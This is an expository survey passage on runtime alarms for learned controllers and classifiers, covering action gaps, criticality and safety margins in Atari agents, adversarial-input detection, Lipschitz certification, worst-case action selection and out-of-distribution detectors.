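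Four of the methods were classifiers that learned the best action directly from labelled states. On the inventory problems, one of these, a neural network, chose the wrong action in 1.2% of states and lost 0.008 in value. Three other methods estimated action values and then chose the action with the highest estimate. The best of these on the inventory problems, fitted Q iteration, chose the wrong action in 21% of states and lost 1.14. Double Q-learning did so in 62% and lost 24.9, so it made about three times as many mistakes as fitted Q iteration but lost more than twenty times as much value.

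Pokou sorted the states by action gap and found that the classifiers' errors were concentrated where the gap was small, while the errors of the value-based methods were spread over a much wider range of gaps. The DQN controller that drove into the obstacle is also value-based, as are many game-playing agents, so an alarm that fires at small gaps would miss many of the serious errors such controllers make.

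The classifiers also had a large advantage. They learned from the correct answers, with up to 6,400 examples for a grid of 825 inventory states or 651 queue states, while methods like Q-learning have to discover good actions from rewards. Nobody has a list of correct actions for a car in traffic, so engineers have to check for each controller whether it errs mainly where errors do little harm.

### How far a value estimate can be off

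A running controller has only estimates of the action values. In *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Pokou proves a boundary stability theorem. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the controller still picks the best action in every state where the gap Δ(s) is greater than 2ε. This is because the estimate for the best action can be too low by at most ε and the estimate for another action too high by at most ε, so the errors can close a gap of at most 2ε. With ε = 0.5, the controller will pick the best action if the gap is 1.2, but may not if the gap is 0.8.

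By the same reasoning, if the controller picks a wrong action, that action's estimated value is at least as high as the best action's, so its true value can be at most 2ε lower. This holds for any number of actions. Small estimation errors therefore can't make a controller choose a disastrous action when a good one is available. The losses can still add up over repeated decisions, to as much as 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ = 0.95.

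These guarantees require a limit on the error in every state, which is usually unavailable for a trained neural network. The network's estimates may be accurate in common situations and badly wrong in rare ones. A faulty sensor is a separate problem because it can make the controller use good estimates for the wrong state. Miscounting a shop's stock by one box hardly changes the values, but a small error in position at the edge of an obstacle can change them a great deal.

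The theorem also works in reverse. If the gap between the two highest *estimates* exceeds 2ε, the chosen action is the best. A small estimated gap is thus a legitimate sign that the choice may be wrong. But the expected loss is greatest some distance from the boundary, where mistakes are less likely. Suppose there are two actions, and the error in the estimated difference between them follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On the boundary, the controller picks the wrong action half the time but loses nothing by it, so an alarm that gives priority to the smallest gaps starts with the states where a single mistake matters least. The expected loss per decision is highest at a true gap of about 0.75σ, where it is 0.17σ. At a gap of 3σ, the controller errs about once in 740 decisions, and the expected loss is 0.004σ.

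### When a wide gap marks danger

Researchers who study game-playing agents have mostly looked for the opposite signal. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) wanted to find the moments when tampering with an agent's input would do the most harm. Their example is the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. While the ball is far away, the paddle's direction makes no difference because there is time to correct it. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move loses the point.

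For an agent that assigns a probability π(s, a) to each action, they measure this with the best-to-worst gap:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a).

The maximum and minimum are over all actions. A well-trained agent has no strong preference while the ball is far away, so c is small, but c becomes large when the ball is close and the agent strongly prefers one move. For agents that estimate action values, Lin and colleagues first convert the values to probabilities using a formula with an adjustable "temperature", which strongly affects the result. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the gap between their probabilities is 0.46 at a temperature of 1, 0.05 at a temperature of 10, and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1.

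Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar idea to help people decide when to trust a robot. On an empty highway, a self-driving car can speed up or slow down a little without consequences, but if the car in front brakes hard, it has to brake at once. They call the second situation a critical state. They define a state as critical either if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a threshold, or if the policy has low entropy, meaning its choice is nearly certain.

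The entropy definition depends heavily on how the policy was trained. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly certain everywhere, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards random behavior, which leaves the policy certain only where the choice affects the outcome. Even with this training, they found the value-based definition more reliable.

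A robot won't necessarily fail in a critical state. In their scheme, a person should take over when a state is critical and the policy either treats it as unimportant or is known to pick the wrong action there. People found this rule hard to apply. In a study of Pong with 72 participants, almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in critical states still chose to take over in a similar one.

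With two actions, the difference in value between the best and worst actions equals the action gap. A boundary alarm fires when this gap is small and a criticality alarm fires when it is large, so they rank the states in opposite order. With three or more actions, both alarms can fire at once, because the two best actions may be nearly equal in value while the worst is much worse.

### Counting the mistakes an agent can afford

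An operator can't tell from a best-to-worst gap of 0.6 how much the choice matters, and nobody had checked how often a large gap means that it matters. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed measuring this directly by counting mistakes. A Pong agent that keeps the ball near the middle of its paddle can make a few wrong moves without losing the point, while one that meets the ball with the edge of the paddle may lose the point after a single wrong move.

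The same team sets out the full method in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). True criticality is the expected reward that an agent loses if n random actions replace its own, starting at time t:

c(t, n) = E[R if the agent follows its policy] − E[R if it takes n random actions and then follows its policy].

R is the discounted total reward from time t on. In Pong, it is in points, with later points counting less.

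In an invented example, the ball is on the far side of the screen, and the true criticality is 0.01 for one random action, 0.02 for two, 0.05 for four, 0.3 for eight and 0.9 for sixteen. If the operator tolerates an expected loss of 0.5 points, the safety margin is eight actions, the largest number tested that keeps the loss within that tolerance. A moment later the ball is close to the paddle, and the true criticality is 0.4 for one random action and 0.8 for two, so the margin falls to one action.

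Computing these figures requires a simulator that can save and restore the game. The program restores the game to the chosen moment, makes n random moves, lets the agent play on, and records the reward. It repeats this at least ten times and stops once the average is probably within 0.2 of the true value. Each trial runs for 459 steps, by which point the discount factor of 0.99 has shrunk rewards to 1% of their original weight.

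This is far too slow for a running system. Grushin and colleagues therefore use the best-to-worst gap, which takes almost no time to compute, as a "proxy criticality" and link it to true criticality in advance. They ran 1,000 games for each agent and examined one moment from each game. They picked half the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of proxy values, because high values are rare. At each moment they computed the proxy and the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

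From these data they built a lookup table. For each proxy value and each n, it gives a loss that the true criticality is estimated to stay below in 95% of cases. While the agent plays, the monitor computes the proxy and looks up the margin, which is the largest n for which this loss, and the loss for every smaller n, is within the tolerance. Collecting the data for two games and two kinds of agent took about a week on a desktop computer, but looking up a margin is almost instantaneous.

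Grushin and colleagues decided against replacing actions with the agent's lowest-ranked one, a seemingly stricter test than using random actions, because the agent's ranking may be wrong and its "worst" action could be harmless. They also rejected the variance of the rewards across actions, because it can be smaller in a riskier situation. Suppose one of 21 actions earns 100 and all the others earn −100. A random choice then loses about 190 on average compared with the best action, and the variance is 1,814. If the rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, a random choice loses only 100 on average, but the variance is 3,667.

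### What the margins caught in Beamrider

The team tested the method on Pong and on Beamrider, a game where the player's ship must destroy enemy ships. They used one agent trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, and one trained with APE-X, which estimates action values as a DQN does. On moments not used to build the tables, the 95% limits held in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions.

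Their best-known result comes from Beamrider. In 47% of the A3C agent's losses, the proxy value just before the ship's destruction was among the highest 5% of all proxy values, which correspond to the lowest safety margins. The figure for the APE-X agent was 22%. An alarm that fired at random 5% of the time would have caught about 5% of losses, so the proxy did roughly nine times better than chance for A3C and four times better for APE-X.

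But "just before" means one game step, a fraction of a second. The average safety margins over 100 games, with a tolerated loss of 1 unit of discounted reward, show how early the warning came.

| Agent | 4 steps before destruction | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |
| APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |

The A3C agent's margin was already well below average four steps before the end. The APE-X agent's margin was still close to average then, so its warning came only in the last few steps. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the A3C agent's errors, but they did not test any interventions. The supervisor would have to react within a step and still have a move that saves the ship.

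Because ships are rarely destroyed, most of the alarms would also be false as predictions of destruction. In a game of 2,000 steps that ends with the loss of one ship, at most one of the 100 flagged steps is the last before the loss. At many of the other flagged steps, the choice probably did matter and the agent chose correctly. A criticality alarm can't distinguish these steps from the ones where the agent is about to fail.

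### Errors of the proxy

The proxy was a noisy measure of true criticality. In Beamrider, up to four random actions often did almost no harm even at the highest proxy values. The proxy also missed important moments in Pong, where intermediate values underestimated the harm from four random actions, even though the A3C agent won nearly every point. An agent that plays well may still have preferences that poorly reflect how much its choice of action matters.

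The lookup table protects against the missed moments by using the 95% limit instead of the average, but at a price. If low proxy values sometimes go with large losses, the margins for all low values have to shrink, and safe moments look dangerous. (The table also leaves out the 5% of sampled moments with the highest proxy values, where data were sparse, so it may have no entry for the most extreme readings.)

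With the APE-X agent in Pong, 32 random actions often did less harm than 16. Some sequences of random actions left the agent in situations it handled badly, so it lost another point after regaining control, and in some cases this was more likely after the shorter sequence. Testing only a few sequence lengths can therefore lead us to overestimate how many mistakes are safe.

A more fundamental problem is that true criticality is low just before many failures, because it compares random actions with the agent's own. If the agent is about to fly into an enemy, random actions would do little or no worse, and may do better. The proxy can still be high then, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice of action matters. The formal definition counts this as a false positive, though it is the most useful alarm for a supervisor. It depends on the agent having learned that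 the situation is important but not how to respond correctly.

### Why the obstacle is different

The example of the vehicle in front of the obstacle is compatible with the result that mistakes near a boundary do little harm. It seems to contradict that result because the vehicle has a third action between the two good ones and because its mistakes repeat.

In this example, the vehicle of de Priester and colleagues has only three commands: full left, straight ahead and full right. As before, it moves forward at a speed of 1 and chooses a command every 0.05 time units. It starts on the center line, 1.0 before an obstacle with a half-width of 0.4, so steering fully to one side takes it past with a clearance of 0.6. At the obstacle, a gust of wind pushes the vehicle back toward the center line by a distance drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.6. The vehicle gets past if the push is smaller than its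 clearance, so any loss of clearance raises the chance of a collision.

The table gives the probability of getting past if the vehicle holds one command for a while and then steers perfectly.

| Command held for | Left | Straight | Right | Gap between best two | Best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 steps | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 12 steps | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

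Left and right tie in every row. Driving straight for one step does little harm, but doing so for twelve steps makes a crash certain. A small action gap is therefore not evidence that the remaining actions are harmless.

The noisy controller can crash without ever choosing "straight". Suppose it steers left from the center line, which does not reduce the probability of getting past the obstacle. The vehicle is now 0.05 to the left of the line. Steering left again would keep the probability at 1.00, driving straight would lower it to 0.92, and steering right would lower it to 0.83. A wrong reading makes the controller steer right, which lowers the probability by 0.17, twice the action gap, and returns the vehicle to the line. After six such mistakes in twelve steps, the losses add up to 1 and the vehicle can no longer avoid the obstacle. Pokou's decomposition, without discounting, gives exactly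 this total. If "straight" were not available, each mistake would lower the probability by exactly the action gap, as the two-action result requires, and the vehicle would still crash.

Making decisions more often reduces the loss from each mistake without making the vehicle safer. With steps half as long, each wrong command in this example loses 0.08 instead of 0.17, but there is time for twelve wrong commands instead of six. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) prove in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that as decisions become more frequent, each action's distribution of future reward converges to the policy's. For a controller that acts many times a second, a tiny gap between actions may only reflect how briefly each action lasts.

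True criticality handles this better because it covers several steps. At the start of the example, replacing perfect steering with random commands lowers the probability of getting past by 0.03 for one step, 0.23 for four and about 0.81 for twelve. With a tolerance of 0.1, the safety margin is two steps. The one-step best-to-worst gap, which Grushin and colleagues use as their proxy, would give no such warning here, because on the center line it stays at 0.08 until almost no chance of getting past is left. Even true criticality becomes misleading as the obstacle gets closer. Halfway through the twelve steps, the probability of getting past is only 0.5, so random commands can lower it by at most 0.5, and the twelve-step criticality has fallen although the danger has grown.

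If the shop alternates between orders of four and eight boxes, it ends up with about as much stock as if it always ordered six, which is probably almost as good as always ordering four or always ordering eight. But a vehicle that alternates between left and right goes straight ahead, which is its worst option. An alarm for dangerous boundaries therefore has to compare committing to one of the tied actions with switching between them, over as many steps as the controller might keep switching. That comparison requires a simulator or a model of the system, because the distance to the boundary and the gap at a single step can't replace it.

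## Tampered observations: detecting and certifying how easily an action flips

An attacker who can alter a controller's observations can use a program to search for a change that makes the controller pick a different action, rather than wait for sensor errors to cause one. In many networks, a change too small for a person to notice is enough. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial. Because the original and altered inputs lead to different actions, a decision boundary lies between them, so a small change can succeed only if the original input is close to a boundary.

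The altered input may end up close to the boundary or well beyond it, depending on how the attacker chose the step. DeepFool moves the input toward the nearest boundary and stops just past it. Other methods take a fixed-size step regardless of how close the boundary is.

An attacker can flip the parcel cart's action without triggering an alarm based on distance to the boundary. The cart steers left when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 is positive, and the genuine reading (0.5, 0) is 0.1 from the boundary. The smallest change that flips the action leaves the reading almost exactly on the boundary. But if the attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.3 (3 centimetres and 0.3 degrees), the reading becomes (0.2, −0.3). The score difference is then −1.6, so the cart steers right, and the distance is 0.32. An alarm with a threshold of 0.2 would fire at the genuine reading but not at the altered one.

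That step was 0.42 long. A step that crosses a boundary ends no farther from the boundary than the step's own length, so a threshold of 0.42 would have caught the change. A distance alarm can therefore catch every successful change up to a given size, but only if its threshold is at least that large. Raising the threshold also causes more false alarms.

### Looking for traces of a search

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a detector that looks for signs that someone optimized the observation, rather than measuring distance to a decision boundary. The detector starts from J(s) = −log p, where p is the probability the agent gives its preferred action at the current observation s. J(s) is near zero when the agent is almost certain of that action, and it grows as p falls.

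The detector computes the gradient ∇J(s), which shows how J changes with each pixel, and takes a small step η that changes every pixel in the direction that raises J:

η = ε · sign(∇J(s)) / ‖∇J(s)‖.

The constant ε sets the size of the step. If J were a straight line, the step would raise it by exactly ∇J(s)·η. The detector's score is the difference between the actual value and this prediction:

score = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s)·η].

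The score is positive when J curves upward along the step and negative when it curves downward. In effect, the detector approximates J as a quadratic around s and measures its curvature in one direction. This needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the policy. Computing the curvature in every direction would be far too slow, because four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input for Atari agents, would require a matrix with almost 800 million entries.

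Curvature can reveal tampering because of how attackers search. In the paper's model, the attacker looks for an input that minimizes the sum of J for the wrong action and a penalty for moving away from the original observation. At a minimum, this sum can't curve downward in any direction, or a small step would reduce it. J can therefore curve downward by no more than the penalty curves upward. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary observations, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the observation. Real attacks don't always reach a minimum, but in the experiments scores were mostly negative during normal play and clearly higher for altered observations, as predicted.

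To set the threshold, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen let the agent play without interference and record the mean and standard deviation of the score. The alarm fires when a score is more than t standard deviations from the mean, and they choose t to give the desired false alarm rate. Suppose the mean is −0.03, the standard deviation is 0.01 and t is 3. At one observation, J is 0.20, the straight-line prediction after the step is 0.25 and the actual value is 0.22. The score is 0.22 − 0.25 = −0.03, which equals the mean, so the alarm does not fire. If the actual value were 0.26, the score would be 0.01, and the alarm would fire because that is four standard deviations above the mean.

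The detector was tested on agents for seven Atari games, including Pong, against six attack methods. The table gives the range of detection rates across the games for four of these methods, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The random-step score is a simpler version that measures how much J changes after a small random step. The odds test is an older method for image classifiers, based on how noise shifts the odds between labels.

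| Attack method | Curvature score | Random-step score | Odds test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of fixed size | 99–100% | 41–99% | 26–91% |
| DeepFool | 86–100% | 27–94% | 23–61% |
| Carlini–Wagner (long search for a small change) | 71–99% | 12–79% | 0.4–12% |
| Elastic net (similar, but changes fewer pixels) | 69–94% | 21–74% | 1–21% |

The curvature score did best on the fixed-size steps. These can land far beyond the boundary, so the score isn't just an indirect measure of boundary distance. When Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tuned attacks to evade the detector, it caught fewer of them, though still more than half in most of the games.

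At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would raise a false alarm about every seven seconds for an agent that acts 15 times a second. It also responds to tampering rather than danger, so it would fire at an altered Pong screen even when the ball is far away and any move is safe. Ordinary sensor noise, which held the vehicle on the center line in front of the obstacle, doesn't come from a search, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to score high.

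### A guaranteed distance

Certification provides what a detection rate can't, which is a guarantee about the input at hand. Suppose the gap between the two highest scores changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. On the boundary the gap is zero, so an input with a gap of g has to move by at least g / L to get there:

boundary distance ≥ gap / L.

(The inequality from Kalita and Singh with the extra factor √2 is for cases where only the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores is known.)

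L is hard to find. A common method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiply these factors together. Suppose a controller has two layers. The first multiplies the offset by 4 and leaves the heading unchanged. The second ignores the offset and multiplies the heading by 3 to give the score gap. At a heading of 2, the gap is 6. The largest factors are 4 and 3, so L = 12 and the guaranteed distance is 6 / 12 = 0.5. If nobody can shift the reading by more than 0.4, the action can't flip.

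The true distance is 2, because the gap changes by only 3 for each degree of heading. The guaranteed distance is a quarter of that, because the second layer's output does not depend on the direction that the first layer stretches most. In a network with many layers, such underestimates can multiply.

The guarantee also works when the controller has only the altered input. If that input's guaranteed distance from a decision boundary is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the original input would have led to the same action. To use this guarantee, engineers need to know how large a change is possible.

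### Networks that abstain near a boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build this check into an image classifier. Their GloRo networks have one extra output, which stands for "no answer". If label j has the highest score, the extra output's score is the largest value of

fᵢ + ε·Lᵢⱼ

over all other labels i. Here fᵢ is the score of label i, Lᵢⱼ limits how fast the gap between j and i can change, and ε is the size of change that the network has to withstand. The sum is what a rival label would score, relative to j, if the attacker made the worst possible change. If it reaches the score of j, the network abstains. A GloRo network therefore gives an answer only when the guaranteed distance is greater than ε.

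Training never treats "no answer" as the correct label, so it penalizes abstention and pushes the network towards shallow slopes and wide gaps. This makes it practical to use a single value of L for all inputs, although on ordinary networks that value is so large that it certifies almost nothing. Leino and colleagues also prove that if a network's local slopes certify some finite set of inputs, another network exists that certifies the same inputs with a single value of L, though training may not find it.

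The table shows their results, with the size of change measured in the Euclidean norm. A size of 0.14 corresponds to changing one color value of one pixel by 14% of its range.

| Test images | Size of change | Correct without the check | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
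| Photographs of 200 kinds of object (Tiny-ImageNet) | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

The check takes almost no computation at runtime because L is fixed after training. Checking all the CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds with this network. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, took more than ten hours but certified more of the images (64.2%).

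As an alarm, however, abstention would fire very often. On CIFAR-10, the network would have abstained on about 24% of the untampered images it classified correctly. Some of these images really are near a boundary, but others lack a certificate only because the bound is loose. When Leino and colleagues attacked the same network with changes of the permitted size, it still classified 69.2% of the images correctly. About 11% of the images withstood the attack but had no certificate.

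They also directly measured how loose the limit on the slope was for CIFAR-10. The computed limit was 15.8, but the steepest slope a search found anywhere was 11.0, and near a typical test image it found only 3.7. The guaranteed distance for such an image may therefore be about four times too short.

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies the same kind of slope limit to policies that learn by imitation, to make them less sensitive to errors in observations. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that removing weights from a policy network never worsens the limit obtained by multiplying the layers' factors. But that limit can be far above the policy's true sensitivity, and a tighter, local limit can rise or fall when weights are removed.

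### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Because a car can't abstain from steering, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use guaranteed bounds to choose an action. Their method, CARRL, works on top of a trained DQN controller. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value across all states within an assumed error of the observed one, then takes the action with the highest bound.

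Suppose going straight has a value of 0.9 if the pedestrian is where observed, but could have a value of only 0.1 if the pedestrian is slightly to one side. Turning left has a value of 0.7 at the observed position and at least 0.5 anywhere within the assumed error. The DQN goes straight because that action has the higher value at the observed position, while CARRL turns left because that action has the higher worst-case value.

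To find these bounds, the program turns each sensor reading into a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. Each unit outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. If a unit's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the program can represent the unit exactly. If the range includes zero, the program encloses the unit's response between two straight lines, which loses some accuracy. A formula then gives the lowest value over all permitted states, without a search. Each reading can have its own assumed error, in its own units.

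In a simulation, a robot moving at 1 metre per second had to reach its goal without hitting another moving agent. The ordinary DQN caused many more collisions when the other agent's observed position was altered, whether by random noise or deliberate tampering. Collisions fell as Lütjens and colleagues raised CARRL's assumed error. The average reward rose too, but only up to an assumed error of about 0.1 metres. Beyond that, the robot tended to run away from the other agent and never reach its goal. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, noise cut the average reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180.

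One pass through the network took about 2 milliseconds with bounds and 1 without. Choosing among all 11 directions took about 20 milliseconds, because the program ran the network separately for each one.

According to Lütjens and colleagues, earlier tests of the underlying method found bounds within 10% of the true values. They attribute the agent's running away mainly to the DQN's poor value estimates. When the assumed error is large, the possible states include many that were rare in its training, and its estimates for those states are poor. They add that even perfect estimates might not help, because every action can look dangerous if the other agent could be almost anywhere.

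An extended version, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a certificate for the chosen action:

loss ≤ (highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of the chosen action).

The loss is how much less the chosen action is worth than the best action in the true state. If no order a shop could place is worth more than 50.6, and the chosen order is worth at least 49.4, the loss is at most 1.2. Where crossing a boundary is harmless, this bound is more useful than a distance to it. A tiny change in the stock count may flip the order, but the certificate shows that the loss is small.

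The same paper tests the method on Pong, where the attacker makes the ball appear lower than it is. The agent considers each possible position of the ball and picks the move whose worst-case outcome is best. It scored best when its assumed error roughly matched the size of the tampering, and a much larger assumed error made it too cautious.

The certificate is limited as a safety guarantee because it applies to the network's value estimates, which may be wrong, and covers only one decision at a time. In front of the obstacle in the road, the worst-case values of left and right also tie when the reading is on the center line, so noisy readings could make CARRL alternate between the two actions as the ordinary DQN did.

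### Certificates for whole runs

Several papers from 2026 certify performance over a whole run. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) computes a guaranteed minimum for the expected utility of a policy's total reward when an attacker can change observations within a fixed limit. Training a policy to be more risk-averse did not steadily raise this minimum, so engineers have to choose the level of risk aversion carefully.

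*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) takes a trained policy and the loss that engineers are willing to accept, and computes the largest set of observation errors that keeps the loss within that tolerance. The permitted error can differ from reading to reading. Across several training methods, tasks and attacks, the actual loss generally stayed under control.

*CORE-RL* (2026) treats the policy as a black box and evaluates it statistically. In one set of tests, it ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each of nine combinations of observation and action errors, then used the number of failures to determine whether the failure probability was reliably below 5%. This avoids loose slope bounds, but the result holds only for the simulated conditions, including how the errors were generated.

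All three give engineers a reason to trust or reject a policy before deployment. A failure probability for whole runs doesn't show which moment of a run is dangerous, so a runtime alarm still needs a measure it can compute for each input.

### Comparing each input with past ones

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler alarm that needs no access to the network. Its tool, Clemont, stores every input with its output. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches the stored inputs for any within a chosen distance that produced a different output. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and shows them to the operator.

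If two inputs with different outputs are a distance d apart, at least one of them is within d/2 of a boundary. An alarm from Clemont therefore proves that a boundary is near. A boundary may also be near when there is no alarm, because the history may contain no similar input. The ratio gap / L can prove that the boundary is far away.

The tests used image classifiers rather than controllers. With 20,000 small photographs of about 3,100 numbers each, comparing an input with every stored image took 3.7 milliseconds, and a search tree on 16 threads took 1.9 milliseconds. With 10,000 larger images of 150,500 numbers each, the plain comparison took 0.26 seconds and used 64 gigabytes of memory. A controller that makes ten decisions a second would collect 20,000 observations in 33 minutes, and the search slows as the history grows. One of the tool's faster search methods works only with the maximum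 norm.

Robust training reduced the number of alarms much more on one set of photographs than on another. The most robust network caused about a fifth as many alarms as the least robust on the first set, but only 8% fewer on the second. Gupta and colleagues intend the monitor to complement robust training, since even the best networks still gave different labels to nearly identical images.

A further problem is that Clemont would raise false alarms on the parcel cart, which repeatedly crosses its decision boundary near the middle of the corridor. Each crossing adds similar readings with different commands to the history. A controller with hysteresis would also trigger alarms, because its command at a given reading properly depends on its previous choice. The comparison would have to include that stored choice as well as the reading.

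### When the alarm reads the same tampered input

All these alarms take the same observation as the controller, so an attacker who alters it may mislead both. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when a monitor can still protect the system. In a simulated mobile phone network, a learned controller balances the load between cells. A monitor estimates the network's state from many measurements and hands control to a simple, verified fallback when the state gets too close to an unsafe region. The attacker can write any value to a limited number of measurement channels.

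If the attacker controls q channels, the channels left after removing any 2q must still determine the safety-relevant part of the state. Otherwise, no monitor can both guarantee safety and avoid interrupting the controller when the system is safe. Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary at any noise level and sufficient when the measurements contain no noise. For example, if three sensors measure the same distance, at most one is corrupt, and they read 5, 5 and 9, then the distance is 5. With only two sensors, reading 5 and 9, there is no way to tell which is right.

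A monitor can stay safe without meeting the condition if it checks every state that fits the readings and hands control to the fallback as soon as any of them is too close to danger. In the simulation, this kept the load deviation at 58% of the safe limit, while a monitor that relied on a single misleading estimate never intervened and let the deviation reach 53 times the limit. But an attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, for example stopping a car in traffic if its fallback is to stop.

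The more effective remedy is to add measurements that the attacker can't reach. With two trusted channels, the simulated network could tolerate one corrupt channel. Three trusted channels determined the whole state on their own, so all six others could be corrupt at once. Choosing which measurements to protect takes calculation, since in this network two trusted channels side by side gave more protection than two far apart.

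The gap / L guarantee covers small changes to every reading and requires no trusted sensor, whereas Al-Eryani's condition covers changes of any size but only on some channels. An alarm set for errors of a few centimetres would have missed the cart's slipped offset sensor, which was a metre out. Two more sensors for the same offset would have outvoted the faulty one, and a single sensor that the engineers had good reason to trust would have overruled it.

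## Image classifiers and runway detection: boundary distance compared with other detectors

A network that labels camera images often has no independent data to check them against, such as readings from a second sensor, so its monitor has to rely on the image and what the network computes from it. Researchers have built many such monitors for image classifiers and have compared boundary distance directly with other detectors.

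The usual baseline is softmax confidence. The softmax formula turns the label scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …).

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the alarm fires when it is low.

### Averaging the distance to every rival label

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, use boundary distance to detect unfamiliar images. For each rival j of the chosen label i, their detector, fDBD, computes the distance in feature space to the surface where the two labels tie:

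Dⱼ = (fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

This is exact for the nearest rival. For the others it can be too short, because a third label may have the highest score at the point where i and j tie. fDBD averages Dⱼ over all the rivals and divides the result by the distance from the image's features z to μ, the average features of the training images:

score = (average of Dⱼ) / ‖z − μ‖.

A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

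Suppose there are three labels, A, B and C, with weights (4, 0), (0, 3) and (1, −4), no added constants, and μ = (0, 0). A familiar image has the features (5, 0). Its scores are 20, 0 and 5, so the network chooses A. The weight differences A − B = (4, −3) and A − C = (3, 4) both have length 5, so the distances to the boundaries with B and C are 20/5 = 4 and 15/5 = 3. An unfamiliar image with the features (12, 9) has the scores 48, 27 and −24, so it also gets the label A.

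| Features | Distance to B | Distance to C | Average | Distance from μ | fDBD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), familiar | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| (12, 9), unfamiliar | 4.2 | 14.4 | 9.3 | 15 | 0.62 |

The unfamiliar image is farther from both boundaries, so an alarm based on distance alone would rate it as safer than the other image. Dividing each boundary distance by the image's distance from μ reverses this ranking.

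Liu and Qin found the same pattern in real networks. The average distance to the boundaries grew as features moved away from the training mean, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The distance from the mean was almost useless as a detector alone, with an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.59 on four sets of unfamiliar images. Dividing the average boundary distance by it still improved the results on all four sets. The largest improvement was on pictures of textures, where the AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.92.

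Averaging the distances to the boundaries with rival classes also helped. Liu and Qin found that fDBD did worse with only the nearest boundaries and improved as they included more.

### Benchmark results

The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, and one trained on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs with a thousand labels. For each network, the unfamiliar images come from four other collections. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector fails to flag when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar images.

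| Detector | CIFAR-10: missed | AUROC | ImageNet: missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61% | 0.90 | 67% | 0.82 |
| Energy (a smoothed maximum of the scores) | 45% | 0.92 | 58% | 0.86 |
| Distance to nearby training features | 34% | 0.94 | 54% | 0.85 |
| fDBD | 31% | 0.94 | 51% | 0.89 |

Like the score gap, fDBD takes almost no extra time, because engineers can compute every ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ in advance. The CIFAR-10 network took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the distance calculation. Searching the stored training features raised this to 1.95 milliseconds, and finding the distances by repeated optimization took almost a second.

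Averaging obscures some large differences between detectors. On the texture pictures in the ImageNet test, fDBD missed 38%, while the search through training features missed only 12%. Even the best detector in the table missed half of the unfamiliar images when used with the ImageNet network. Liu and Qin cut that to 21% by combining fDBD with Scale, which adjusts the features before the detector uses them.

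In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on two main network designs. They sorted the unfamiliar image sets into near, middle and far by how much each differed from the training images, then used statistical tests to find which scores tied for first place.

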